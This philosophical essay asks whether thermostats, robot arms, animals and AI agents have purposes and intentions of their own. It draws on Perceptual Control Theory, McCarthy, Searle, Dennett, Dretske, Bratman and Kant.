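Powers mostly wrote as though he accepted this. In a 1959 manuscript he called feedback systems "always goal-seeking", and his 1986 essay treated purpose as part of what makes something a control system. Cziko agrees that engineered and living control systems both behave purposively, though he thinks their references come from fundamentally different sources. *The Things We Do* describes Marken's computer program in which several numbers drift about a screen and the user's mouse pushes all of them at once. One number is a control system and resists being pushed, and Cziko remarks that it feels quite alive. He writes that it goes where it intends to go and adds in brackets that the programmer supplied the intention, evidently seeing no conflict between the two statements.

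On the narrow reading, only references that a system sets for itself count. The argument for it runs:

1. A purpose belongs to whoever or whatever sets the reference.
2. The user sets the thermostat's reference.
3. Therefore the purpose of keeping the room at 20 °C belongs to the user, and the thermostat has no purpose of its own.

Yin comes closest to this. He calls the thermostat "a teleological machine", but he also writes that it has no preferred temperature and that "the preference belongs to the user." His position is unclear, because he names control as the chief difference between the behaviour of living and non-living things, yet agrees that a thermostat controls the temperature. Perhaps by non-living things he meant rocks and pendulums, since he separately names internal references as the chief difference between organisms and "existing man-made control systems". The word "existing"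 leaves open the possibility that a future machine could have internal references too.

The two conclusions are compatible, because the thermostat might have a purpose, as the broad argument concludes, without having one of its own. They would conflict only if a thing had to set a purpose itself in order to have it, and Yin gives no argument for this.

The narrow argument also has a doubtful first premise. Suppose a visitor's bag brushes against the dial and moves it from 20 °C to 27 °C without anyone noticing. The heating will now hold the room at 27 °C, and will work harder if someone opens a window. The visitor set the reference, but neither he nor anyone else wants the room at 27 °C. If there is a purpose here, it can only be the thermostat's. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that there is no purpose, only a machine in the wrong state. That position is consistent, but it explains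 the thermostat's behaviour no better, because the mechanism that makes the boiler run longer when the window opens is the same at 27 °C as it was at 20 °C, when someone wanted the result.

*Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for self-organising machines that use very little power, instead distinguishes systems by whether they can currently modify their own reference. A thermostat typically cannot, whereas a natural control system always can. A thermostat that began at its maker's setting and later learned to change it would be grouped with organisms by this standard, but with machines by the narrow argument, which depends on how the reference was set.

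### A sealed thermostat and a frog's reflex

If a factory sets a thermostat to 20 °C, glues the dial in place and seals the case, the thermostat, like Cziko's driver, has no buttons that anyone can press. The glue doesn't change how the thermostat regulates the room, so it would be odd to think that the glue had given the machine a purpose. Other people's inability to reach an organism's references therefore can't be all that matters about them.

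The sealed thermostat still fails the test in *Ensoul*, because it cannot change its own setting. Some animal behaviour fails it too. If an experimenter disconnects a frog's brain from its spinal cord and puts an irritating chemical on its foreleg, the frog wipes the chemical off with its hind leg. Yin cites a 1980 study in which researchers moved the foreleg and the frog still reached the spot, although this took a quite different movement. Yin takes the reference in such reflexes to be roughly zero irritation. The frog's brain can no longer change that value, and there is little reason to think that the spinal cord can change it by itself.

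So the claim that natural control systems can always modify their references is too strong. An intact frog could probably put up with the irritation if it had something more urgent to do, so it has more control over its goals than a frog in this condition. But the wiping works the same way in both frogs, and it would be strange to call it purposive only in the intact frog because its brain might have intervened but didn't.

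### Machines that set some of their own references

Powers simulated a robot arm that set some of its own references. His program Arm 1, described in *The Things We Do*, keeps the arm's fingertip on a target that the user moves in three dimensions. Robot designers usually had the machine calculate which joint angles would put the fingertip on the target, and then which forces would produce those angles without overshooting. Powers instead used seven simple control systems, which make neither calculation.

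Six of the seven systems form two levels. Each of the three upper systems uses visual input to control the distance between the fingertip and the target in one direction, with a reference of zero. The horizontal system sets the reference for the shoulder's side-to-side angle, the vertical system sets the reference for the shoulder's up-and-down angle, and the depth system sets the reference for the elbow. The seventh system keeps the robot facing the target. A later version, Arm 2, included gravity and realistic limb movements, and could learn to point more effectively.

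If the user moves the target, the shoulder may go from 30 degrees to 45. The machine sets the 45-degree reference itself, just as a person's visual system sets the references for her shoulder when she points at something. Powers's program contains no such figure, and the user, by moving the target, only disturbs the distance that the upper systems are controlling. But Powers did choose the upper systems' references of zero, and the arm cannot change them. By the standard of the narrow reading, then, the arm has some purposes of its own, but they all serve a purpose that belongs to Powers.

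Whether a goal comes from outside also depends on where one draws the boundary. The shoulder's reference comes from outside the shoulder's control system but from inside the arm. The same is true of a thermostat in a house. Cziko lists turning up the thermostat among the ways people regulate their body temperature, along with putting on a sweater and adding a log to the fire. A woman who turns the dial because she feels cold is acting as a higher-level control system that sets the reference of a lower one, so the thermostat is to her roughly what the shoulder's control system is to the arm. This may be why it seems natural to say that the preference is hers, since we credit a goal to the whole system that includes its source and don't usually say that a shoulder has goals.

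But not everything a machine does without instruction is a goal of its own. Powers and two sociologists wrote another program, Gather, in which simulated people cross a screen full of obstacles. In one run, four of them follow a fifth, and each controls only its distance from the leader, from the others and from the obstacles. When the leader stops, the four end up in an arc around it. Nobody programmed the arc, but it is not a goal of the simulated people either, because none of them senses it or would act to restore it if an obstacle spoiled its shape.

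Few robots have had as many levels of control as Powers's arm. *PCT and Beyond* (2016), which considers how PCT might help in building machines that communicate, notes that negative feedback is widespread in robotics but that mainstream control engineering tends to focus on a single loop. It recommends arranging internal preferred states in a hierarchy, as PCT does. A robot with many levels would then set most of its references itself, and its designers would have to specify only those at the top.

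Software agents that write their own sub-goals have a similar structure. When a user asks an agent based on a language model to arrange a trip to Lisbon, the agent might list sub-goals such as finding flights, comparing hotels and checking the dates. If it then compares its results with the list and acts on the differences, the items work as references that the agent set, and the user set only the overall goal of arranging the trip.

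Unlike the arm, these agents receive a request as text, just as they receive the web pages they read, so it resembles a passenger's request to a driver more than a press on the "accelerate" button. Cziko's contrast would therefore group these agents with the driver. That seems too generous to an agent that adopts any goal it is given, because such an agent is as much at its user's disposal as a thermostat. The main difference between the driver and a cruise control is that he can refuse a request; it matters much less that he hears it.

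### Goals from evolution and from breeders

If a goal set from outside does not count as a purpose, then some of an organism's goals do not count either. A robin pecks for worms, ignores the seeds that sparrows eat, and later gives its chicks food it has worked hard to get. The robin did not choose these goals, just as the thermostat did not choose 20 °C. Cziko thinks that evolution explains why the robin has them, and that no study of the robin's own hierarchy will.

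A thermostat that holds a room at 20 °C serves its user's purpose. Natural selection has no preferences, so a robin feeding its chicks is not serving evolution's purpose in the same way. Yin writes, "Biological organisms do not serve any user." They control their own essential variables, which keeps them alive, and some philosophers hold that only a thing that maintains itself in this way can have purposes of its own.

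This reply gives a good reason to call the robin's purpose its own, but it doesn't show that the robin would have lacked a purpose of its own if it had been made to serve someone else's. Shepherds bred sheepdogs over many generations to round up sheep for them, so the dogs' inclination to herd comes partly from other people's intentions and serves a user. Yet a young collie that slips out of the yard to round up the neighbour's ducks plainly has a purpose, and it is not the shepherd's. By the same reasoning, deliberate design should not by itself prevent a machine from having a purpose of its own.

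A collie differs from a thermostat in many other ways. For example, it also wants food and rest, and it may give up on the ducks when it is tired. These differences are about how the goal fits in with the rest of the animal, and they would be the same if the collie's ancestors had learned to herd without help from shepherds.

### What an outside source takes away

A system can still behave purposively when its reference is set from outside, but an outside reference can limit its autonomy, meaning its ability to revise its goals in light of other things it controls. A demonstration in *The Things We Do* shows the difference between purposive behavior and autonomy. Two people each hold one end of a pair of knotted rubber bands above a table with two coins about ten inches apart. One has agreed to keep the knot over the coin farther from him. The other can bring his hand to rest over the nearer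 coin whenever she likes by moving her own end.

She controls where his hand goes, and she suggested the goal of keeping the knot over the coin. But he is behaving purposively throughout, and her trick works only because he is. It fails if he gets bored with the game or has a reason to keep his hand away from the nearer coin. The same was true of the people in Powers's tracking experiments. As Powers noted, an experimenter whose subject holds the pointer in the wrong place can only stop the experiment and persuade the subject to aim for a different place.

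A thermostat controls only one variable, so it has no other goal that could conflict with a new setting. People control many variables, and can override even quite basic references to serve other goals. The reflex that withdraws a hand from heat has a reference for how much heat to tolerate, and someone carrying a hot cup across a room can raise it. Yin suggests that the reference at the next level might be not to drop the cup, and at the level above that, not to embarrass oneself. People can override references only within limits, because an essential variable that strays too far will kill a person regardless of her preferences.

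Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. *Ensoul* similarly places an outfielder much further along a cognitive continuum than a thermostat, because he can control many variables for different tasks.

One can also test whether a goal is set from within by applying the test for the controlled variable to the reference itself. If someone turns an ordinary thermostat down from 20 °C to 15 °C, nothing in it opposes the change. A second control system could sense damp in the walls and adjust the thermostat's setting to keep them dry. If someone then turned the thermostat down, the walls would grow damp and the second system would turn it up again. This machine would resist changes to its temperature setting, as the driver may resist a passenger who nags him about his speed. The setting would therefore be more the machine's own than an ordinary thermostat's is, although an engineer designed both.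 But if someone changed the reference for damp, nothing in the machine would change it back.

A person's goals can correct one another. If a woman's blood pressure settles at too high a value, the neurons that regulate it will maintain the new value as they did the old one. But she may learn of the problem from her doctor and start taking tablets because she also wants to see her children grow up. Her learned goals can correct an inherited reference, just as hunger can end a fast she has chosen. In the damp controller, correction runs only downwards from a value the engineer chose, though PCT does not rule out a machine in which it runs both ways.

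## Whether a designed goal makes a machine an intentional system

The damp controller resists changes to its temperature setting, but only for the sake of a value that an engineer chose. It is tempting to conclude that its goal was the engineer's all along. On this view a machine's goal is a derived purpose, which it has only because somebody else gave it, and a derived purpose adds nothing to the purposes of the people it came from. Applied to a thermostat, the argument runs:

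1. A thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C only because an engineer built it to regulate temperature and an owner turned the dial.
2. If a thing has a goal only because people gave it that goal, its goal is nothing more than theirs.
3. So the thermostat's goal is simply the engineer's and the owner's, and a complete list of the goals in the house could leave the thermostat out.

The first premise is true of nearly every thermostat. The second is true of a signpost, which points to Leeds only because people put it up to direct travellers there. If everyone forgot what signposts were for, it would no longer point to anything. But a thermostat keeps regulating the temperature after its owner has forgotten she has one. If its goal were only her goal, neither could be met without the other.

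### A lamp under the thermostat

Suppose the thermostat hangs above a desk lamp, which keeps the air around the sensor 5 °C warmer than the rest of the room. With the dial at 20 °C, the boiler stops when the sensor reaches 20 °C and the rest of the room is only at 15 °C. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs longer and brings the sensor back to 20 °C. This is excellent control by the test for the controlled variable, but it leaves the owner in a cold room.

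UC Davis' *Cold Feedback Identifies Issues With Thermostat Placement* describes an office whose occupant could change the thermostat setting but still found the room chronically cold. University staff visited and found the thermostat directly behind a computer monitor, which would have warmed it much as the lamp does.

In the lamp case, the thermostat's goal is met while the owner's is not, so they are different goals and the second premise is false as stated.

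Someone could defend the premise by arguing that the engineer had two aims. She wanted warm rooms, and to get them she wanted the sensor to stay at its setting. The lamp separates the means from the end, but both were hers, so the thermostat still has no goal that a person didn't have first. This defence works for the lamp and for the dial that a visitor's bag knocked to 27 °C, because the engineer wanted the sensor to stay at whatever temperature the dial showed. It doesn't work for a dial that has slipped on its shaft and reads 20 °C while the mechanism holds the sensor at 23 °C, because nobody ever aimed at 23 °C.

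The argument still holds for the room. The thermostat doesn't sense the temperature at the far wall, so 15 °C there is a failure only relative to the owner's goal. If she turns the dial up to 25 °C to allow for the lamp, she will get her 20 °C. When somebody switches the lamp off at bedtime, the room will climb to 25 °C, which is also a failure only relative to her goal.

### Effects that matter only to the user

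In discussing one of four blunders he thought had held cybernetics back, Powers explained in 1978 why people describe the thermostat's goal as a warm room. People design artificial control systems for people to use, so designers and users care about what a system does to the world around them. But such a system is useful only if what it senses depends strictly on the effect the user wants, so the designer must protect its input from all other influences. In the lamp example, this protection failed. If the designer succeeds, the system will appear to control the effect the user wants.

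Powers used the term "objectification blunder" for describing a control system by effects that matter only to somebody outside it. In his redrawing of the engineers' standard diagram, he suggested relabelling the arrow marked "output" as "irrelevant side effects". The new label applies even to a living room warmed by a thermostat. The lamp example supports this, because the thermostat does exactly the same thing whether or not the living room gets warm.

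Powers thought that B. F. Skinner had made the same mistake about animals. Skinner concluded that consequences control behaviour, which is how it looks to a researcher who decides when a rat gets food pellets. Powers wrote that the behaviour of a natural system is "not a show put on for the benefit of an observer". He argued that, from the rat's point of view, behaviour exists only to control the consequences that affect the rat.

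The first premise of the argument from derived purposes contains this mistake. It describes the thermostat's goal as a temperature for the room, which is the owner's description, so naturally the goal turns out to be the owner's. The mistake is harmless in ordinary life, but it matters when someone wants to know what the machine itself is doing. A householder who thinks of her thermostat as keeping the house warm will be right on most days, and Powers allowed that engineers who only want gunners to hit their targets lose nothing practical by making the same mistake.

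Gordon Pask usefully distinguished a purpose *for* a system from a purpose *in* it. Von Glasersfeld explained the distinction with a cigarette lighter, but a thermostat is a better example. A lighter has no reference signal, so the only purpose in it is the one its designer had for it. A thermostat has a reference signal, so the purpose in it can differ from the purpose for it. The purpose for it is a comfortable room, while the purpose in it, which can be identified with the test for the controlled variable, is to keep its sensor at 20 °C. If a builder installs the thermostat above a lamp, both purposes stay the same, but keeping the sensor at 20 °C no longer keeps the room comfortable.

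### McCarthy's three beliefs

If the thermostat has a goal that is not just its owner's, a further question is whether that goal is *about* anything. PCT's vocabulary suggests that it is, since perceptions "represent" and reference signals "specify". But some kind of representation is easy to find. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, David Chalmers remarks that one can naturally construe a thermostat as representing the world's temperature, since it captures the distinction between hot and cold. He was arguing that, by Lloyd's own reasoning, a thermostat would do very well as a model of consciousness. It is harder to settle whether a thermostat represents anything apart from how people construe it.

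In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy described in some detail how a thermostat could be treated as an intentional system. His thermostat turns the heat off when the temperature is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the temperature is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. On his account, it also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

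McCarthy had criteria for a good ascription of beliefs to a machine. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and arise from observation, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The ascription should also be economical, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. The thermostat's three beliefs meet these criteria, and he noted that thermostats built in quite different ways would share them.

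He also considered a second version, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. These beliefs are very nearly PCT's perception and reference signal. He couldn't decide which version was better, but thought that anyone interested in thermometer errors would want the machine to have a belief about what the temperature is.

The lamp is a case of this kind, and McCarthy described a similar one. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), a reply to his critics, he imagined telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. He thought this was a proper use of the child's concepts, and it is certainly a good way to tell the child what will happen.

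McCarthy's description of the thermostat conflicts with the PCT description. In his, the thermostat has a false belief about the room and fails to achieve its goal of an OK room, whereas in PCT it senses the air around it correctly and achieves its goal. One could equally well ascribe to it three beliefs about the air at the sensor and the goal that this air should be OK. These beliefs would be just as consistent and as few, would arise from observation, and would lead to the same actions, so McCarthy's criteria do not favour either set. He expected that systems of practical interest would not have radically different ascriptions that were equally good. Perhaps these two are not radically different, but they differ on whether the thermostat is mistaken and whether it has achieved its goal.

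In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which show the difficulty more plainly. They warn the buyer not to put the control on a radiator, where it will "think" that the entire room is hot and lower the blanket's temperature, leaving the bed too cold. McCarthy said that the manufacturer could have left out the quotation marks. The control responds to the air around it, the manufacturer says that it thinks about the room, and the buyer cares only about the bed. The word "think" helps the buyer decide where to put the control, but it doesn't help decide whether the control's state is about the surrounding air, the room or the bed.

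McCarthy could answer that he offered only a useful way of talking. He was even willing to say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows the room is too cold, because saying so helps whoever comes to fix it. By that standard, "the room" is the right choice for the child and "the sensor" is the right choice for an engineer looking for the lamp. But then what the thermostat's states are about depends on who is asking, which is strange if those states are beliefs.

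### Searle's reply

John Searle thought this approach was absurd. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) held that any study of the mind starts from the premise that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument, but he did say what a real belief would need: content that could be true or false, a "direction of fit", and the possibility of being strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational. He also objected that if "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, then a liver might too, and nobody could say what distinguishes minds from everything else.

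McCarthy called this a misunderstanding. He ascribed beliefs only to systems about which someone's knowledge is best expressed that way, and he did not think telephones and light switches qualified. He treated thermostats as a limiting case, like 0 and 1 in arithmetic. Nobody would have invented numbers just to count sets with at most one member, but a theory of numbers that left out 0 and 1 would be worse.

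In Searle's best-known argument, a man follows rules for rearranging Chinese characters and gives sensible answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. The argument is about programs, and a thermostat with a bimetallic strip doesn't run one. His argument about robots is more relevant. He imagined himself inside a robot, shuffling symbols without knowing that some came from its camera and others drove its legs. He would have no idea where the robot was going, and he concluded that the robot had no intentional states either.

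A thermostat, like Searle's Chinese room, could have a man inside it. Whenever a light comes on, he pulls a lever. He doesn't know that the strip in the next room switches on the light or that the lever starts the boiler, and he has no thoughts about the temperature. But the loop that includes him still holds the sensor at 20 °C, and would still pass the test for the controlled variable. His ignorance shows that a part of a control system needn't know what the system controls, which PCT authors would readily accept. McCarthy made a similar reply to the Chinese room argument, distinguishing the person from the process he carries out. If Searle is right that the thermostat has no intentional states, the reason must be something other than the man's ignorance.

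Searle's other reason is that intentionality in people and animals comes from causal features of their brains, and that anything else with intentionality would need equivalent powers. Without an account of which features matter, nobody can check whether a thermostat has such powers, though it would be very surprising if its metal strip did.

In PCT, a control loop contains a simple version of one of Searle's own requirements, "direction of fit", which is a difference between beliefs and desires. A belief that doesn't fit the world is at fault and ought to change, whereas a person whose desire doesn't fit the world tries to change the world. In a heating system's control loop, when the temperature falls, the perception changes to follow it, while the reference stays the same and the boiler changes the temperature. The two signals have opposite roles, even though they may be equal voltages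 in identical wires.

### Derived intentionality

According to Searle, people talk about thermostats as they do because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we extend our own intentionality to them. He later distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of things like printed sentences. The printed sentence "The room is at 20 °C", for example, is about a room only because people use it to mean that.

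Derived intentionality fits the markings on the thermostat's dial. The "20" means 20 °C in the room because people read it that way, and when the lamp is on, the dial misleads the owner as an out-of-date timetable would. If she scrapes off the numbers, the dial loses its derived content, but the boiler starts and stops as before because its timing depends on the position of the screw behind the dial, which nobody reads.

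So derived intentionality doesn't explain the thermostat's behaviour. Either the position of the screw isn't about anything, and the thermostat behaves purposively without being an intentional system, or the position is about something for reasons that don't depend on anyone reading it. Searle would choose the first option. That option is coherent, and PCT's definition of purpose allows it, because the definition doesn't require a reference signal to mean anything.

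### Dennett's stance and his vending machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. He described three ways to predict what a thing will do, which McCarthy illustrates with household machines. Someone taking the physical stance would study how a thermostat's bimetallic strip bends. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing works as its makers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing whether it contains gears or circuits. Someone taking the intentional stance credits the thing with beliefs and goals and predicts that it will do what it believes will achieve those goals. In Dennett's view, to have beliefs and goals is to behave in ways that the intentional stance predicts reliably and well.

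By this standard a thermostat is an intentional system, though a very simple one. But the lamp raises the same problem as before. We could say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C and wrongly believes that it is, or that it wants the sensor at 20 °C and rightly believes that it is, and both descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour.

In "True Believers", a lecture published in 1981, Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices, so nothing inside the mechanism makes its states about temperature. He then imagined giving it a second way to detect the cold, such as an eye that could spot shivering occupants, and more ways to respond, such as ordering fuel. With each addition, fewer things in the world would fit the pattern of its inner states, until it would be hard to interpret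 them as being about anything except the warmth of that house.

This seems to be the right way to think about the lamp. A thermostat with a second sensor on the far wall, and a circuit that compares the two readings, could detect an error when they differed by 5 °C. One could no longer describe all its states equally well as being about the air at the first sensor. The original thermostat has no such error state, so there may be no answer to whether its states are about the room or the air at the sensor.

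In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett describes a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a coin of the right size and weight drops through the slot, the machine enters a certain state and releases a drink. If someone uses a metal slug of the same size and weight, the machine has made a mistake. Dennett then imagines the machine in Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same physical properties and the owner wants quarter-balboas. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the same state now counts as detecting a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug.

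Whether a thermostat has made an error depends entirely on whose use of it counts. Suppose an owner wants to store apples at 15 °C, but her thermostat's dial goes no lower than 20 °C, so she puts a lamp under it to keep the room cooler. The sensor, the boiler and the room behave just as they would if the lamp were there by accident, but nobody would say that the lamp had fooled the thermostat. Smithsonian magazine's *The Things People Do To Foil Energy-Saving Buildings* suggests that some office workers do the opposite and put popsicles on thermostats to force the heat up. To the building's manager this looks like deception, but to the workers it is a way of raising the setting. The thermostat controls the same variable whether or not its response counts as an error.

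Dennett thought that if the vending machine has only derived intentionality, then so do people, because natural selection "designed" their inner states for particular surroundings much as an engineer designs a coin detector. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry her frozen body safely until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and sometimes bargain with other robots. All its goals derive from hers, although in time they might come to differ. Dennett argued that if this is enough to deny the robot goals of its own, then people have none either, because they stand in the same relation to their genes.

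The reply has force against anyone who relies on derivation alone. Larry Hauser similarly argues in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (1993) that critics must apply any criterion for thinking to people and machines alike, and must drop it if it implies that people don't think. But Dennett's comparison works better for his robot than for the thermostat. The robot has enough ways of finding out about its surroundings that it could discover some of its own mistakes, which the thermostat could not do wherever it was installed.

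### Dretske on learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske asked when and how the meaning of an inner state can explain what a system does. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she sings does not explain the break, because the glass would have broken whatever the word meant.

He began with indicators, which are states that vary reliably with something else. The bend of the strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature. The bend closes the switch because of its shape, and a strip bent by hand would close it too. What the strip indicates explains only why it is connected to the switch. An engineer connected it because she knew that it indicates the temperature. This fact therefore helps to explain the thermostat's behaviour, but the explanation depends on what was in the engineer's mind and not on anything in the thermostat.

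Dretske thought learning was different because no one else connects the internal state to the behaviour. A kitten at first ignores the rattle of a tin. Because the rattle regularly means food, a brain state that registers it comes to send her to the kitchen. The state has that effect *because* of what it indicated in her own past. Its meaning therefore explains her behaviour without appeal to anyone's intentions, even if a person was shaking the tin. Dretske did not extend this to instincts, since selection explains why animals with a certain wiring exist but not why a particular animal's indicator has the effect it does.

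The ordinary thermostat fails Dretske's test, for a better reason than Searle gave. The thermostat with a box that reconnects its wires at random comes close to passing. The box stops changing the wires when the room is no longer below 10 °C. The sensor then controls the boiler in the right direction because of what it indicated during the rewiring, and no engineer chose the resulting connections. An engineer did design the box, but the kitten's ability to learn was likewise a product of natural selection.

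If the box has its own sensor elsewhere in the room, the question about the lamp also has an answer for this machine. The wiring survived because it warmed the room at the box's sensor, so the first sensor's state arguably has the function of indicating room temperature, which it performs badly under a lamp. With a lamp that adds 12 °C at the first sensor, the room would settle at 8 °C and the box would start changing the wires again. The changes might well make things worse, but the cold room would count as a failure by a standard inside the machine, whereas with the ordinary thermostat it would not.

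Copied machines pose one difficulty for Dretske's view. If a factory copied the wiring that the box had found into a thousand new thermostats, they would all behave like the original. But only the original would have a history of learning, so only its behaviour could be explained by what its states mean. This matters much more for AI systems than for kittens, because developers train a neural network once and then run many copies of it. One could answer that the copies inherit the original's history, as a reprinted book inherits its author's meaning, but that looks like derived content again.

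Whether a thermostat represents the temperature of its sensor or of the room is a question that also arises, on a larger scale, for AI systems. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing or desiring that something is the case. One of his aims is "thought logging", which would record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A thought log for a thermostat under a lamp could say "the room is at 20 °C" or "the sensor is at 20 °C", and somebody would have to choose. An AI system has far more inner states, and they are related to one another, which should narrow the choice as Dennett expected, but anyone keeping the log would still need a theory of what determines a state's meaning.

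### What an intention needs beyond a reference signal

A person can want something without intending to do anything about it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy proposes that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He was tempted to make this the definition of intention, but offered it as one axiom among several. His own thermostat doesn't meet the condition. It has beliefs only about the room, not about whether the heat is on, so it can't believe that it will turn the heat on. The thermostat therefore has a goal but no intentions.

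As a definition, the condition would also attribute to people intentions they don't have. A woman who turns up the heating on a cold night believes that she will increase her gas bill and that she could do otherwise, but she doesn't intend to increase it. PCT better explains this difference between foreseeing an effect and intending it. The bill is a side effect rather than a controlled variable, since she would do nothing to bring it back up if the gas company gave her a discount.

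McCarthy mentions that the philosopher D. M. Armstrong wanted an intention to include an element of servo-mechanism, meaning a commitment to perform the action one way or another. A reference signal seems to meet this requirement, because it persists until the system achieves the specified perception and makes the system's actions vary with circumstances. The thermostat has this persistence but only one way of acting, while Powers's robot arm can reach the same point with different combinations of joint angles.

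Commitment involves more than persistence. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that an intention settles a question and then shapes later thinking. Somebody who intends to spend Saturday in Leeds stops wondering whether to go, starts wondering which train to catch, and turns down an invitation to Bristol. She can reconsider, and should if her mother falls ill, but she doesn't do so constantly. A thermostat's setting is more stable than most human plans, but it would be odd to call the thermostat committed, because it has never had an alternative to consider.

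PCT can account for part of this, because choosing a train serves the trip to Leeds much as an elbow angle serves the position of the robot's fingertip. It can also describe a person who tries to be in Leeds and Bristol at once as another case of the conflict between the two machines in the shared office. Bratman would say that such a person is also irrational, which PCT is less able to explain, since the two machines conflict without being irrational.

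Reasons raise a similar problem. In posts from 1993, Powers described a person looking for his car keys under magazines and chair cushions. If someone asked what he was doing, he might truthfully answer that he was getting a haircut. This answer gives his reason for searching, which Powers took to be the higher-level goal that the search serves.

This is quite a good explanation of why the man is searching. It even predicts that he will stop looking for the keys if a friend offers him a lift to the barber. But his reason for searching also depends on his beliefs that he needs the keys to drive and needs to drive to get to the barber. If he learned that the barber was closed, he would stop, even though nothing about the keys had changed. The damp controller has no state that corresponds to the belief that heating dries walls, so it has nothing that new information could correct. PCT is compatible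 with such states, and Powers allowed for memory and imagination in people, but a reference signal alone doesn't provide them.

In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy imagined a home climate controller that shows what beliefs add to a designed goal. It knows each family member's preferences, detects who is in the room and works out a compromise. Someone who finds the room too hot might suppose that a valve is stuck, that the machine regards Grandpa as more important, that it has mistaken her for Grandpa, or that it has forgotten what she likes. PCT can describe these, respectively, as a blocked action, a reference chosen for somebody else, a wrong perception of who is present, and a lost reference. The four problems call for different remedies. A plumber can fix the valve, but if the machine has mistaken her for Grandpa, somebody needs to tell it who she is. Unlike with the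 thermostat, ascribing beliefs and goals to this machine helps people work out what is wrong and how to fix it, and an engineer could find the states those terms refer to.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that sophisticated language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from what people observe, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or the details of the machinery. They then argue from the links between mental capacities. Answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending.

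The last of these links is the doubtful one here. People also observe that the thermostat turned off the boiler. If that is an action, then acting implies intending only if thermostats have intentions. If it isn't, Cappelen and Dever need a way to tell actions from mere operations before they can use the link. They have much more evidence for language models, which can be asked why they did something and will give an answer that fits with their other answers, though that answer may not report what actually produced the behaviour.

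PCT suggests a way to check whether a machine has an intention. Suppose a software agent arranging a trip to Lisbon writes that it intends to book the Friday flight because its user has a meeting on Saturday. That sentence is evidence of an intention, but an experimenter can get better evidence by interfering. She could cancel the flight and see whether the agent looks for another way to arrive by Saturday. She could also move the meeting to Monday and see whether the agent reconsiders the flight and changes the hotel booking. If it does these things reliably, its plan survives obstacles and changes when the reason for it no longer holds, which is most of what Bratman asked of an intention. An agent that still books the Friday flight after the meeting has moved has a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one, whatever reasons it gave.

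## The view that only living things have purposes of their own

If a thermostat's switch jams and the room freezes overnight, the people in the house suffer, but the thermostat is none the worse. A rat that goes without food for long enough dies, and whatever in it was looking for food breaks down too. Several philosophers think that this difference determines which things can have purposes of their own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

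1. A thing has purposes of its own only if it has needs, so that success and failure matter to it.
2. A thing has needs only if it has to keep acting in order to go on existing.
3. Only living things have to do that.
4. Therefore only living things have purposes of their own.

The argument doesn't depend on who set the goal or what the goal is about. Even if a thermostat chose its own setting and had true beliefs about the room, a cold night would not harm it.

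### Kant's watch and tree

The contrast behind this argument is old, and its best-known version is in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Each wheel in a watch is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel makes another. A watch doesn't replace its missing parts, repair itself or produce more watches. Kant concluded that the cause of its arrangement lies outside it, in a maker with a plan. A tree does replace lost parts, repair itself and produce more trees. It also grows its leaves, which in turn keep it alive. Kant called such a thing a natural end. Its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, a condition a watch also meets, and they must produce one another, which the parts of a watch don't do.

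By Kant's standard, a toilet tank is in the same class as the watch, even though the parts of its control loop affect one another in a circle. The valve only changes the float's position. The float came from a factory, and if it cracks, nothing in the tank will repair it.

Kant separates two claims in *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77. One is that certain natural things could come only from a cause that acts on intentions. The other is that people, given how their minds work, can make sense of those things only by thinking of such a cause. He defends only the second, which is about human judgement. Anyone who thinks that trees really have purposes and watches don't must therefore go further than Kant and show that the difference is in the tree itself.

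### Jonas on serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that living things have purposes of their own, and machines don't, because living things have needs. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), he argued that Wiener and his colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, explains the argument with a torpedo steered by a human pilot. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo only serves it. Now suppose a mechanism connecting sensors to the rudder replaces the pilot. It does the pilot's job, but it is just another part of the torpedo and, like the casing, can't keep itself from decaying. Jonas saw no reason to think that the pilot's purpose had passed to the mechanism or to the torpedo as a whole.

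Jonas also argued that a pilot who is only following orders acts as a robot would. One can describe his steering quite well in terms of feedback, but that doesn't explain why the ship should go where it is going. The commander decided that, and may have orders too. According to Jonas, the chain of orders can end only with somebody who has "ultimate concerns".

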